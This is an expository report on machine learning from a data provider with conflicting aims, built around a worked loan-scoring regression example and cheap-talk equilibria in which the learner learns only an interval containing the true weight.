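# Learning from a data provider whose loss function differs from the learner's

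## The data provider, the learner and what each wants

Supervised machine learning fits a prediction rule to examples labeled with the right answer. The standard theory assumes that the examples may be few or noisy, but that nobody picked or altered them to influence the resulting rule. Often, though, one party holds the examples, another fits the rule, and the holder cares which rule results. The holder can alter examples, invent some or leave some out, so the party fitting the rule must decide how much of the data to believe. Economists have studied such conflicts since the 1970s as problems of agency and strategic communication. Computer scientists began studying the machine-learning version around 2008.

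The *provider* holds the data and sends the learner a *report*, which may be the true dataset, an altered one or just a statement about the data. The *learner* chooses the prediction rule after seeing the report.

### Three loan applicants

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which loan applicants are scored on two features, income and credit score, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The data cover three people: one with the top income and the bottom credit score, written (1, 0), one with the reverse, (0, 1), and one at the top on both, (1, 1). Their labels, which measure how well each person qualifies for a loan, are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The paper leaves the parties abstract, so in this report the data provider is a loan broker who holds the records, and the learner is a lender who fits the scoring rule.

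These pairs of features and labels make up the dataset. A *hypothesis* is a candidate prediction rule, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner considers. In this example the class contains the linear rules, which multiply income by a weight w₁ and credit score by a weight w₂, then add the results. Choosing a hypothesis therefore means choosing the two weights.

To compare hypotheses the lender needs a loss function, a penalty for each wrong prediction. With squared loss the penalty is the square of the gap between the predicted score and the label, and the total over the three applicants is

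L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 0.2)² + (w₂ − 0.2)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 0.8)².

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the data received. Dividing the total by three gives the average and does not move the minimum, so the lender can work with L directly. Setting its two derivatives to zero gives

2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the weights are equal, so each is 1/3. The fitted rule gives the three applicants scores of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which are about 0.13 too high for the first two and 0.13 too low for the last. No linear rule of this form does better. For example, weights of 0.2 would match the first two labels exactly but give the last applicant 0.4 instead of 0.8. The pair (1/3, 1/3) is the lender's *ideal hypothesis*, the one it would choose if it saw the true data and decided alone.

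The lender wants to minimise the expected loss over all future applicants, which Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, call the risk. The lender cannot compute the risk, so it uses ERM, which minimises an estimate of it, the average loss over a sample. Learning theory bounds the error of that estimate on the assumption that the examples are a random sample. The bounds no longer apply once somebody with a stake in the outcome has edited the examples, and a rule optimised on such data may be very poor, as Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012) point out in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*.

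Suppose the broker raises the last label from 0.8 to 1.0 and the lender runs ERM on the result. The right-hand side of both equations goes from 1 to 1.2, and both weights go from 1/3 to 0.4. The first applicant's score rises from 0.33 to 0.40, although the broker didn't change that record. Edits can also destroy information without pushing the fit in any particular direction. Aryal and colleagues mention a report that keeps the labels and changes every feature to 1. The lender then sees three identical applicants with different labels. Its best fit makes the two weights add up to 0.4, the average label, but it learns nothing about how much income matters relative to credit history.

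Both calculations assume that the lender takes the report at face value. A lender who knows that brokers like high scores will discount the report, and a broker who expects this may exaggerate further, so the data-quality problem becomes a game in which each anticipates the other.

### One party decides, the other knows

The relation between broker and lender is a variant of what economists call the principal-agent relation. Ross (1973) defined it as one in which one party, the agent, acts for or on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. Here the broker, as data provider, is the agent, and the lender, as learner, is the principal. In the textbook case an employee acts while the employer watches from a distance, but in the data problem the lender makes the decision, and the broker, which has the knowledge, can influence it only through what it tells the lender.

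The data provider's and the learner's aims partly overlap. In the loan example, the broker wants both weights to be somewhat larger than the lender does. But the broker's preferred rule still depends on the data. If income turned out to predict repayment better than expected, both parties would want more weight on it. Because of this overlap, the lender might learn something from a report it cannot verify.

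The distorted aim may be the learner's rather than the provider's. Aryal and colleagues mainly have in mind a person who gives data to a company's recommendation system, suspects the company of tilting the results towards its own products, and skews the data in self-defence. The analysis is the same whichever side has the distorted aim, because the outcome depends only on the gap between the two sides' ideal hypotheses.

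In the model of Aryal and colleagues, the learner knows exactly how the provider's goals differ from its own. Both parties know both utility functions, the range of possible reports and the probability distribution from which the dataset came. Only the dataset itself is private. They defend this as the standard convention, and neighbouring fields make similar assumptions, but it is generous to the learner. A real lender may be sure that brokers prefer high scores but have only a rough idea by how much, in which case it cannot simply subtract the exaggeration.

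Economists also distinguish hidden information from hidden action. The broker's hidden information is that the true labels are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Its hidden action is how carefully it gathered them, for instance whether its staff checked payslips before assigning a label or guessed. A broker can deliver bad data through carelessness, with no wish to inflate anything, or gather excellent data and lie about it. A rule that removes the reason to lie need not give anybody a reason to work harder, so the two problems need different remedies. Most of the theory of conflicting losses concerns hidden information and assumes that the provider already has good data. Effort matters chiefly once the learner starts paying for it.

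Dekel and colleagues take an example from a study of logistics at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Zara used regression to forecast each week's demand from past sales and store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended largely on sales in their own stores, which gave them a reason to request too much. The researchers who studied the system believed that managers frequently asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected that the warehouse was short of a popular item, though this was their judgement, not a measurement. Managers know things about local customers that headquarters does not, so headquarters would lose useful information if it ignored their requests, but its forecasts would be less accurate if it took them at face value.

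### Poisoning and strategic classification

Two better-known research areas look similar. In *data poisoning*, an attacker injects or alters training data to degrade the model. A Zara manager does not want this, because a forecast unrelated to demand would be useless to the store as well. According to Aryal and colleagues, work on poisoning assumes the learner trains directly on the corrupted samples, whereas their own learner knows that the report is strategic and tries to infer what true dataset could lie behind it. The second area is algorithms that tolerate corrupted data. Dekel and colleagues distinguish these from their own work, which aims to discourage people from corrupting the data in the first place.

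The distinction is less sharp than these descriptions suggest. An attacker who tampers with a security filter's training data to get past it later also has a goal beyond causing damage. The more important distinction for the learner is whether the other party's preferred model has anything in common with its own. If the two have nothing in common, a report the learner cannot verify is worthless, and the learner can only try to limit the harm. Even that would be difficult in the loan example, because the broker supplied all three records and the lender has no clean ones to use instead.

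*Strategic classification* concerns people who change their features to suit an existing rule. Podimata (2025) describes the usual order of events in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. The learner announces a decision rule, each person sees it and adjusts his or her features with some effort or expense, and the rule then scores the adjusted features. Suppose the lender has published the weights (1/3, 1/3). The applicant at (1, 0) opens a few credit accounts, which raises her credit score from 0 to 0.5. The weights stay the same, so her loan score rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

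Unlike the applicant, the broker acts before the rule exists and tries to shape it. He controls a whole dataset, including the labels, and loses nothing by entering false data. He also cares about the scores the rule will give to everyone, while the applicant cares about her own. In strategic classification, some adjustments are real improvements. Podimata gives the example of a student who studies more to pass an admission threshold and becomes a better candidate as a result. Reporting a false label, however, never makes it true. Podimata's review accordingly sets aside the work on people who misreport labels as a separate subject.

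### Four ways in which the models differ

Models of the conflict between provider and learner differ most importantly in whether the learner can check reports, whether it can commit in advance, whether payments are possible, and how many providers there are.

Economists call communication *cheap talk* when reports are free to send and nobody can verify them. Formally, the set of messages a sender can choose from does not depend on the facts (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*), so the broker can claim a label of 0.8 or 1.0 whatever the truth is. If the broker must attach checkable evidence, such as payslips, the broker can withhold a payslip but cannot attach one that does not exist. A message can also be credible because it is expensive to send. In the classic models of signalling, which Sobel (2013) recalls in *Giving and Receiving Advice*, workers may buy education of no productive use simply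 to convince an employer.

*Commitment* is the learner's ability to fix, before the report arrives, how it will respond to each possible report. The lender might announce that it will never let a weight exceed 0.35, whatever the broker sends. The announcement matters only if the lender will keep to it when a report makes a higher weight look right. Without commitment, the lender will do whatever seems best once it has the report, and the broker can plan its report around that. Wolitzky notes that commitment by the receiver (here, the learner) makes more outcomes possible, since its response no longer has to be the best one once the report has arrived. Strategic classification assumes commitment by having the learner announce its rule first.

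The provider may also be able to commit, for example by binding itself to a disclosure policy before it sees the data. Frechette (2017) uses the provider's (the sender's) ability to commit to place three standard models in one framework for laboratory experiments. If the sender cannot commit, the model is cheap talk when messages are unverifiable and disclosure when they are verifiable. If the sender has full commitment and its messages are unverifiable, the model is Bayesian persuasion. In this literature, "commitment" without qualification may refer to the provider's or the learner's, so the two are easy to confuse.

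Payments can directly change the provider's aims. The Zara study suggested that the company might in time reward managers for accurate forecasts, in addition to the existing rewards for sales. Meir and colleagues accept that payments can achieve a great deal in theory, but do not use them because legal or ethical considerations often rule them out and they are notoriously difficult to implement on the internet.

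When there are several data providers, each has to consider what the others will report. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008), in *Strategyproof classification under constant hypotheses*, studied a simple case in which several self-interested parties report yes-or-no labels and the decision maker must choose one answer for everybody. Their later paper illustrates it with a committee of teaching assistants deciding about a strike at the Hebrew University. Each member reports how many assistants in their department are for and against, and the committee goes by the total. In the economics department, 60% are against. If the department has 100 assistants, an honest report adds a margin of 20 votes against the strike. A representative who claims that everybody objects adds 100, which serves her department's majority better. National banks would be similarly tempted to misreport if a central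 bank used their figures to set a single interest rate and each wanted the rate that suited its own country.

Having several providers can also help the learner, because it may be able to compare their reports and catch a contradiction. In Aryal and colleagues' model, the learner has only one provider, cannot check the report, pays nothing for it and cannot commit in advance to how it will respond.

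## How different losses lead to different best hypotheses

The broker and the lender can agree on every figure in the three loan records and still want different weights. The broker may want higher scores regardless of the data, care more about some applicants than others, or penalize errors differently from the lender. A penalty the lender adds to its own loss can also make their preferred weights differ, and so can disagreement among several providers.

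### A fixed shift

Suppose the broker earns a commission on each approved loan and wants more generous scores across the board. Aryal and colleagues represent such a wish with a *bias vector* b, the provider's ideal parameters minus the learner's for the same true data. In their loan example b is (0.1, 0.1), and the provider's loss is

‖X(w − b) − y‖².

Here w is the pair of weights, y is the list of labels, and X is the table of features with one row per applicant, so Xw is the list of predicted scores. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries of the list inside them. If b is zero, the formula is the lender's own squared loss.

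Substituting v = w − b turns the formula into the lender's loss with v in place of w, which has its minimum at v = (1/3, 1/3). Adding b back gives the broker's ideal, (13/30, 13/30), or about 0.43 for each weight. Compared with the lender's ideal, this raises the first two applicants' scores by 0.1 each. The third's score rises by 0.2 because she is at the top on both features and both weights have risen.

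The same algebra applies to a company that first fits an accurate model and then skews its predictions, a case that Aryal and colleagues include in their framework. Applicants get the same scores whether the extra 0.1 comes from training or from a later adjustment.

### Different weights on the same errors

Now suppose the broker has no wish to inflate anything, but most of his business comes from people like the third applicant, so an error on her score matters λ times as much to him as an error on either of the others. His loss is

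(w₁ − 0.2)² + (w₂ − 0.2)² + λ(w₁ + w₂ − 0.8)².

The two weights are again equal at the minimum, and setting the derivatives to zero gives each of them the value

(0.2 + 0.8λ) / (1 + 2λ).

With λ = 1 this is the lender's 1/3. It rises to 0.36 at λ = 2 and to 0.39 at λ = 10. As λ grows it approaches but never exceeds 0.4, the value at which the third applicant's score is exactly right, so no value of λ produces 13/30.

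Reweighting the other two applicants would not help either. At 13/30 all three scores are above the true labels, so cutting both model weights slightly would reduce all three errors, and a broker who gives every error some weight would not choose 13/30. A broker who weights the applicants' errors unusually still wants accurate scores and disagrees with the lender only about whose errors to tolerate, whereas a broker who wants the shift would accept less accuracy for everybody in return for higher scores.

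The disagreement over weights also varies with the data. If y₃ stands for the third label, the broker's ideal differs from the lender's, in each weight, by

(λ − 1)(y₃ − 0.4) / (3(1 + 2λ)).

With λ = 2 and the third label at its true value of 0.8, the gap is about 0.03. If the third label were 0.2, the gap would be negative and the broker would want lower weights than the lender. If it were 0.4, the gap would be zero, because weights of 0.2 and 0.2 would fit all three labels exactly.

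More generally, a hypothesis that fits every point exactly is best under any weighted squared loss with positive weights. Such a loss is a sum of terms λᵢeᵢ², where eᵢ is the error on example i and λᵢ is its weight, so it is never negative and is zero only when every error is zero.

Large neural networks can often fit all their training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained such networks with different weights on the examples. These weights influenced the networks early in training, but the effect faded over successive passes through the data as long as the network could classify every training example correctly. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect.

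The sum-of-squares argument does not quite explain this, since the usual losses for classification approach zero without reaching it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a mathematical account based on how gradient descent, the standard training method, selects among the many models that separate the data. But *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the results on neural networks all concerned losses with exponential tails, which shrink exponentially as the model grows more confident in a right answer. Those results do not establish that weights are irrelevant to large networks in general.

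Weights do matter when the fit is imperfect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of retraining only the last layer of a large network, which often has too few parameters to separate the data. They asked how much weight the rarer of two classes needs for both to have the same error rate. With abundant data, the weight is the ratio of the class sizes, so a class that makes up 20% of the examples needs a weight of 4. With only five examples per parameter, their formula for squared loss and normally distributed features gives a weight of 7. In tests on photographs of celebrities, where 21% had straight hair, the best weight also rose as the retraining data became scarcer. A provider who cares about equal error rates and a learner who counts every example once would favor very different hypotheses here.

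If many hypotheses fit every example in the dataset exactly, they can still give different scores to future applicants, and the broker may care which one the lender ends up with.

### Different shapes of loss

Two parties can also disagree about how the loss from a single error grows with the error's size. Suppose a Zara store could have sold 10, 12, 13, 15 and 50 shirts in five comparable weeks (invented figures), and headquarters needs one number x as its forecast for the next such week.

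Under squared loss, headquarters chooses the x that minimises the sum of (x − y)² over the five figures y. Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean, which is 20. Under absolute loss, it minimises the sum of the distances |x − y|. Raising x by one shirt moves it one closer to every larger figure and one further from every smaller figure, so the sum stops falling at the median, 13, where equally many figures lie on either side.

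*Pinball loss* penalizes forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high at different rates. If demand y exceeds the forecast x, the loss is τ(y − x), and if demand falls short, the loss is (1 − τ)(x − y), with τ between 0 and 1. Suppose a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold shirt, so that τ is 0.75. Raising the forecast by one shirt between 13 and 15 reduces the loss by 0.75 on each of the two larger figures and increases it by 0.25 on each of the three smaller ones, a net reduction of 0.75. Beyond 15, the same step reduces the loss by 0.75 on one figure and increases it by 0.25 on four, a net increase of 0.25. The best forecast is therefore 15, the 0.75 quantile of the five figures. When τ = 0.5, pinball loss is half the absolute loss.

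A manager whose pay depends on sales and who doesn't pay for leftover stock has a τ close to 1. At τ = 0.9 the manager's best forecast is 50, while headquarters, using squared loss, would plan for 20, although both know the same five figures. Most of the gap comes from the one exceptional week. If demand that week had been 15 shirts, the mean would be 13 and the manager's forecast 15. Squared loss gives disproportionate weight to large errors, as *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) notes, so the mean is far more sensitive to outliers than the median. If demand that week had been 100 shirts, the mean would have risen to 30 and the median would have stayed at 13.

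However, different losses can lead to the same best hypothesis. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) describes a family of losses that lead to the same quantile. One replaces x and y in the pinball formula with g(x) and g(y), where g is any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm. This changes the penalty for each error but not the order of the figures, so the best forecast for the five weeks is the same. The conflict depends on where the two losses have their minimum. The parties may still disagree if they must choose a restricted rule, such as a straight line, instead of a single number, because the changed penalties can alter which errors the best rule makes.

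Two honest, well-informed forecasters can give very different forecasts if they are minimizing different losses. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset whose value is the square of a normally distributed quantity with a variance σ² that changes from day to day. A forecaster who knows σ² should forecast σ² under squared error, but 0.455σ² under absolute error. If the penalty is the absolute error divided by the forecast, the best forecast is 2.366σ², about five times as high as under absolute error. Over 100,000 simulated days, a "pessimist" who always forecast 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96) than a "statistician" who knew the variance and forecast the true mean (0.97).

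Such mismatches are probably common, since businesses and academics tend to use different measures. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 9% of business respondents used squared error and 44% used absolute percentage error, whereas squared error was the most popular measure in the academic journals he reviewed. He recommends that anyone requesting a forecast either disclose the loss in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean. This prevents misunderstandings between honest parties, but the store manager would still have a reason to ask for too many shirts.

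### Passing on the data or only the model

An honest provider with different aims does no harm by handing over the raw data. If the broker gives the third applicant double weight but sends the three true records, the lender still gets (1/3, 1/3), because it runs its own fit and does not use the broker's weights.

Suppose the broker honestly sends only his fitted model, the weights (0.36, 0.36). Even if the lender knows about the double weight and the applicants' features, it cannot recover its own ideal from these weights, because the broker has combined three labels into two weights in proportions that suit his loss. Labels of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 would lead him to this model, but so would labels of 0, 0 and 0.9, for which the lender's ideal weights are both 0.30, or labels of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.72, for which they are both 0.36. Similarly, the mean cannot be recovered from the store manager's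 honest median of 13. A known fixed shift is easier to handle, because a lender who receives an honest 13/30 can subtract 0.1 to get its ideal exactly.

*A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2020) analyses the wider problem of an analyst who reports to many readers with different prior beliefs. An appendix extends the model to readers with different loss functions. The analyst has no conflict of interest with any reader and commits in advance to a reporting rule. The paper compares two measures of such a rule. *Decision risk* is a reader's expected loss if she must adopt the reported figure, and *communication risk* is her expected loss if she can read the report and then choose whatever she judges best.

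Andrews and Shapiro's main example is a 1996 trial of deworming drugs in which 15 treated children gained 0.9 kg on average and 14 children on a placebo gained 1.0 kg, so the estimated effect is −0.1 kg. If one is sure that deworming cannot reduce a child's weight, zero must be closer to the truth, and a reader who has to adopt the reported figure would prefer it. A reader who can draw her own conclusion would rather see −0.1, since it is weaker evidence for a large benefit than zero is. The researchers published the two group means. Andrews and Shapiro report that a later review identified four trials with negative estimates, and that none of the four had rounded its published estimate up to zero.

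They also prove that the two standards can be incompatible. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well for every reader and better for at least one. Suppose that some possible report would be a bad decision whatever the truth, as a negative effect is here, and that the data can call for at least as many different responses as there are possible reports. Then no rule is admissible under both decision risk and communication risk. Reports that are good to act on directly leave out information that another reader could have used.

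The older literature they cite recommends that an analyst who has room pass on the data or a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the unknown quantity. What is sufficient depends on the recipient's loss function. A lender who fits by least squares needs only the coefficients and right-hand sides of the two equations for the weights, while one who uses absolute loss needs the individual records. If the broker doesn't know which loss the lender uses, the safe choice is to send the full dataset.

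### Steering a learner who runs plain ERM

So far we have assumed that the broker is honest. If he wants the fixed shift and knows that the lender will run ERM with squared loss on whatever data it receives, he can get exactly his ideal by reporting labels of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. The right-hand side of both equations for the weights then goes from 1 to 1.3, and the lender fits each weight as 1.3/3 = 13/30.

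The broker finds these labels by adding Xb to the true ones. This raises each label by the amount the shift would add to that applicant's score, here 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The method works for any dataset and any b, as long as the new labels stay within any cap. The lender's new scores miss the false labels by the same amounts, and in the same directions, as its original scores missed the true ones, so the lender cannot detect this lie by checking whether the data look consistent with a linear rule.

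Some losses reduce what a data provider can gain from a small manipulation. In the shirt example, a manager who alters one figure can move the mean as far as he likes but can't raise the median above 15. But if he supplies all five figures, as the broker supplies all three loan records, he can also set the median to any value.

Since the lender knows b, it might fit the reported data and subtract 0.1 from each weight. This undoes the shift if the broker expects the lender to be naive. A broker who expects the subtraction will add the shift twice and report labels of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. The fitted weights are then 1/3 + 0.2, and after the subtraction the lender deploys 13/30 again. If the lender subtracts 0.2 instead, a broker who expects this will add the shift three times.

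The lender cannot end this escalation by subtracting more. If the lender subtracts k times b, the broker's best reply is to add (k + 1) times b, and the lender's best reply is then to subtract that same amount. In a stable outcome, each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's. With fixed amounts, this would require k to equal k + 1, so any stable outcome must involve strategies other than exaggerating and discounting by fixed amounts.

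Aryal and colleagues define an *equilibrium* of the reporting game as follows. The provider's strategy specifies which report to send for each true dataset, possibly at random, and the learner's strategy specifies which hypothesis to choose after each report. After receiving a report, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each dataset, given the provider's strategy and what the learner knew beforehand. In equilibrium, every report the provider sends is best for the provider given how the learner will respond, and every hypothesis the learner chooses is best for the learner given those probabilities.

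### The simplified loss used in the theory

To solve for equilibria, Aryal and colleagues replace both losses with simpler ones. The first step is exact. Write w* for the lender's ideal hypothesis. The errors at any other w, Xw − y, are the errors at the ideal, Xw* − y, plus X(w − w*). When one squares and adds, the cross term disappears because the derivative of the loss is zero at w*. The extra loss from using w instead of w* is therefore

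(w − w*)ᵀXᵀX(w − w*),

where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. In the loan example, if the two weights miss the ideal by d₁ and d₂, this comes to d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)², with one term for each applicant. A lender that deploys the broker's 13/30 misses by 0.1 on both weights and suffers an extra loss of 0.06. Its smallest possible loss was 0.053, so the loss more than doubles.

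In the second step, Aryal and colleagues approximate XᵀX with the identity matrix, so the learner's loss becomes the squared distance ‖w − w*‖² and the provider's becomes ‖w − (w* + b)‖². They describe this as a standard assumption in the literature on strategic communication. It makes the problem much smaller, because datasets with the same ideal hypothesis w* become interchangeable. A learner who cannot tell which of several datasets is the true one does best by deploying the average of their ideal hypotheses, weighted by probability.

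A fixed gap b between the provider's and the learner's best hypotheses describes the commission-driven broker well. It is less accurate for a provider whose weights or loss shape differ from the learner's, because the gap then changes with the data and can change sign.

Dropping XᵀX also misrepresents which rule each party would prefer when it cannot have its ideal. Suppose the broker must choose between the lender's ideal, which is 0.1 too low for him on both weights, and a rule that is 0.12 too high on income and 0.12 too low on credit score. By plain distance the lender's ideal is closer, at 0.02 against 0.029. By the broker's actual squared loss it is worse, at 0.06 against 0.029, because the other rule's two deviations cancel for the applicant who has both features. Under the true loss, the best value of one weight depends on the other. If the lender had to set the income weight 0.1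 too high, it would lower the credit weight by 0.05 to compensate, whereas under plain distance it would leave the credit weight unchanged.

If the lender already knows the applicants' features and only the labels are private, the distortion is easy to correct. The lender then knows XᵀX and can change coordinates so that the true loss becomes plain distance, with b stretched or rotated to match. But in the model of Aryal and colleagues, the features are private too. Only the provider then knows how much an error in one weight matters relative to an error in another, and no single change of coordinates is right for every dataset.

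The choice of loss affects the learner's best reply even with just one weight. Suppose a report leaves two datasets of the same size equally probable. In the first, the ideal weight is 0.2 and the squares of the incomes add up to 1. In the second, the ideal weight is 0.6 and they add up to 3. Under the simplified theory, the best choice is the average, 0.4. Under the true loss, the same error in the weight produces three times as much loss in the second dataset, so the best choice is 0.5.

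## Reports that cannot be checked: one parameter

Suppose the lender now scores applicants on income alone, so that a hypothesis is a single weight. Call the weight it would fit to the true data the *true weight*, w*. The broker wants the lender to deploy w* + b, where b is positive and both parties know b. They cannot reach a stable outcome by exaggerating and discounting by fixed amounts. A stable outcome does exist, but in it the lender learns from the broker's report only a range that contains w*.

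*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who privately knows one number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. Economists already understood the extreme cases. If both parties want the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth, and if one party's gain is always the other's loss, the report is worthless. According to Wolitzky, Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and Crawford and Sobel's paper came from thinking about the cases in between. Aryal and colleagues apply the model to machine learning by letting the private number be the hypothesis the learner would fit to the provider's true dataset.

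### The game and its uninformative outcome

Both parties know the *prior*, the probability distribution from which the dataset came, but only the broker sees the dataset. Under the simplified losses, the lender loses (w − w*)² and the broker loses (w − w* − b)², so the dataset affects both losses only through w*. After receiving the report, the lender updates the prior by Bayes' rule and minimizes its expected loss by deploying the average value of w* given the report.

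*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) uses a small example in which w* is 0, 1/2 or 1, with probability 1/3 each, and b is below 1/4. Suppose the broker reports "low" when w* is 0 and "high" otherwise. After "low", the lender deploys 0. After "high", 1/2 and 1 are equally likely, so it deploys their average, 3/4. The broker has no reason to deviate. When w* is 0, he wants b, which is nearer to 0 than to 3/4, and when w* is 1/2 or 1, he wants more than 1/2, which is nearer to 3/4.

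Complete honesty is also an equilibrium in this example. Suppose the lender takes reports at face value and w* = 0. The lender then uses 0 if the broker tells the truth and 1/2 if he claims the next value up, and the broker's target b is closer to 0. The possible values are far enough apart that even the smallest lie overshoots his target. When w* can take any value in a range, the broker can exaggerate by exactly b, so complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

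One equilibrium exists for every prior and bias. In it, the broker sends the same report for every dataset, so the lender learns nothing and deploys the average under the prior. The lender would ignore any other report too, so the broker gains nothing by sending one. Economists call this *babbling*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, describes it as a channel that the agents ignore. Aryal and colleagues call an equilibrium *influential* if at least two of the reports that the provider actually sends lead the learner to respond differently. Babbling is always an equilibrium, so the question is whether an influential one also exists.

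### Why reports divide the range into intervals

Now let w* take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose that in some equilibrium one report leads the lender to deploy r, and another leads it to deploy a higher weight s. The broker's gain from getting s instead of r is his loss at r minus his loss at s:

(r − w* − b)² − (s − w* − b)² = (s − r)(2w* + 2b − r − s).

Since s − r is positive, the gain rises steadily with w*. It is negative when w* is below (r + s)/2 − b, zero at that value, and positive above it. The broker prefers whichever of the two weights is nearer to his target w* + b, which rises with the true weight.

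Brokers' choices between the two responses therefore follow the order of their true weights. If a broker with a true weight of 0.4 prefers s to r, a broker with a true weight of 0.5 gains even more from s and also prefers it. If we count all reports that lead to the same response as one report, the true weights behind each response form an unbroken interval, and the intervals come in the same order as the responses. The lender learns from the report only which interval contains w*, however detailed the report looks.

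At the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the broker must be indifferent between the two responses. If he strictly preferred the higher one there, so would brokers whose true weights were slightly below the boundary, and they would switch reports. Write tᵢ for the boundary (the *cutpoint*), mᵢ for the average true weight in the interval just below it and mᵢ₊₁ for the average in the interval just above. The lender deploys these averages, so indifference means

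tᵢ + b = (mᵢ + mᵢ₊₁)/2.

The condition is also sufficient. If the broker is indifferent at every cutpoint, the rising gain ensures that everyone below a cutpoint prefers the lower response and everyone above it prefers the higher one, so nobody wants to switch.

On a range from 0 to 1, there can be at most 1 + 1/(2b) intervals, whatever the prior. The average mᵢ is at most tᵢ, and mᵢ₊₁ is at most tᵢ₊₁, so the cutpoint equation implies that every interval except the lowest is at least 2b long.

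Aryal and colleagues give this argument for squared loss. Crawford and Sobel proved the result for a much wider class of preferences. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

### The formula for a uniform prior

If the lender considers every value of w* from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average over an interval is its midpoint. The cutpoint equation then simplifies to

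tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The broker is always tempted to claim the next interval up. At the cutpoint the temptation just fails, because the upper interval is so wide that its midpoint overshoots his target by as much as the lower midpoint falls short. High reports are therefore vaguer than low ones.

Suppose there are n intervals and the lowest has length ℓ. The lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on must add up to 1, which gives nℓ + 2b·n(n − 1) = 1, or ℓ = 1/n − 2b(n − 1). Adding up the first i lengths gives the cutpoints:

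tᵢ = i/n − 2b·i(n − i).

The lowest interval must have a positive length, so n intervals are possible only if 2b·n(n − 1) < 1. Two intervals, the fewest that can influence the lender, require b < 1/4, so a broker whose bias is a quarter of the range or more cannot tell the lender anything. Three intervals require b < 1/12, and four require b < 1/24. The maximum number of intervals grows slowly as the conflict shrinks, and at b = 0.01 it is still only seven.

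### Two partitions in full

With b = 0.1, the bias on each weight in the original loan example, two intervals are possible but three are not, because the lowest of three would have length 1/3 − 0.4, which is negative. The cutpoint is 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the intervals are [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 1], and the lender deploys the midpoint of the reported interval, either 0.15 or 0.65.

A broker with a true weight of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of the lender's responses, 0.15 and 0.65. If the true weight is 0.25, he wants 0.35 and prefers 0.15, which misses by 0.20, to 0.65, which misses by 0.30. If the true weight is 0.35, he wants 0.45 and prefers 0.65. The lender then deploys 0.65, although it would have chosen 0.35 if it had seen the data. It accepts such errors because the same report might have come from a broker with a true weight of 0.9.

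The broker still sends a dataset, but he can send any dataset whose fitted weight lies in the same interval as w*. If w* is 0.6, the lender deploys 0.65 whether the broker sends the true records or invented ones with a fitted weight of 0.9. Even from thousands of records, the lender learns only which of two intervals contains w*.

Halving the bias to b = 0.05 adds one distinguishable report, since three intervals now fit but four do not. The cutpoints are 1/3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.13 and 2/3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.47, and the lender deploys about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The interval lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, each 0.2 longer than the last.

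Partial influence of this kind may show up in ordinary searches. Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, apply the same equilibrium idea to a shopper (the data provider) who sends a query to a website (the learner) that profits from more expensive goods. When they searched a well-known shopping site for headsets costing at most $19, the second result cost $21 and the others on the first page cost less than $19. The cap influenced the results, though the site did not apply it literally. One search cannot show that the site was deliberately giving less weight to the shopper's stated limit, since an imprecise filter could produce the same list.

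### What the missing information costs

Within an interval of length L, the lender deploys the midpoint, and the average squared error is the variance of a uniform distribution, L²/12. The true weight falls in that interval with probability L, so the lender's expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over the intervals. For b = 0.1 this is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If the lender learned nothing, its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-interval report reduces the expected loss by about 63%.

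The broker's expected loss is always the lender's plus b². His error is w − w* − b, and since the lender deploys the average of each interval, w − w* averages zero there, so the cross term in the expected squared error is zero. At b = 0.1, the broker's expected loss is about 0.041 and the lender's is 0.031. If the broker could commit to telling the truth, the lender would deploy w* exactly, which would reduce the broker's loss to b² = 0.010 and the lender's to zero.

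| Bias b | Intervals | Weights deployed | Learner's expected loss | Provider's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (babbling) | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 1 (babbling) | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

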